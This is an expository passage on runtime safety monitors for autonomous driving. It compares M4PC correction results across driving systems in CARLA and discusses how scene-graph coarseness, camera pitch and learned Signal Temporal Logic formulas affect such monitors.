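Toledo and colleagues tested M4PC in CARLA on TCP and InterFuser, which rely on end-to-end networks, and on Pylot, which has separate modules. Each system drove ten routes five times. The table shows the average driving scores, which combine progress along the route with penalties for collisions and broken rules. The last two columns differ only in where M4PC got its scene graph.

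| System | No correction | M4PC, graph from the simulator | M4PC, graph from the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 76.9 | 87.2 | 80.0 |
| InterFuser | 59.4 | 69.7 | 60.1 |
| Pylot | 69.0 | 80.5 | 75.4 |

Perfect object lists raised every score by more than ten points, but lists from the cameras raised them by only 0.7 to 6.4. The smallest gains could be chance, because the results varied so much between drives. InterFuser hit pedestrians an average of 0.26 times per drive without correction, 0.10 times with perfect lists and 0.12 times with camera lists. But TCP's collisions with vehicles rose from 0.10 to 0.22 per drive with camera lists. Toledo and colleagues report that UniAD has trouble detecting very close objects, which is a serious weakness for a rule that applies only within 10 m.

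Another option is to train the model with a penalty for commands that break a rule. This method, called T4PC, raised InterFuser's score to 64.1, more than M4PC achieved with camera lists. But it offers no guarantee for images unlike those in training, and it needs access to the model's weights.

A monitor's scene graph can also be too coarse for the rule. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues, 2026) uses scene graphs and temporal logic to search 850 real driving recordings for particular situations. It starts from an open-source graph generator that assumes every road has three lanes and sorts distances into bands. One band runs from 18 to 30 m, so the graph cannot express a limit of 25 m.

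The generator also assumes that the car never tilts. In the example camera's image, the feet of a pedestrian 25 m away are 56 pixels below the horizon. If hard braking tips the car's nose down by one degree, the feet appear about 17 pixels higher, and the generator would place the pedestrian 36 m away. Braking would then make the rule stop applying. Ramdhan and colleagues corrected the positions using the recordings' existing annotations and detailed maps, which an ordinary car may not have.

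Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can supply facts that such annotations lack. Ramdhan and colleagues asked one about the weather and the road surface, and its answers agreed closely with human labels. They also used it to detect whether a school bus had extended its stop sign. A monitor could use the answers about the road surface to apply a longer stopping distance when the road is wet.

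Locating people precisely is harder. DriST, a 2025 monitor, uses vision-language models to build the whole scene graph from real images, but Toledo and colleagues note that it does not detect lanes. It could therefore report that a pedestrian is nearby but not whether she is in the car's lane, and the braking rule requires both.

A monitor can also work without an object list. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning short formulas that predict violations from sensor data. The method learns from simulated drives, where the simulator shows whether a violation followed. The formulas use Signal Temporal Logic, which expresses conditions on measured quantities over time, such as "the closing speed stays above 5 m/s for one second". A person can read and question such a formula, but its accuracy on real roads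 depends on how closely the simulated drives match real ones.
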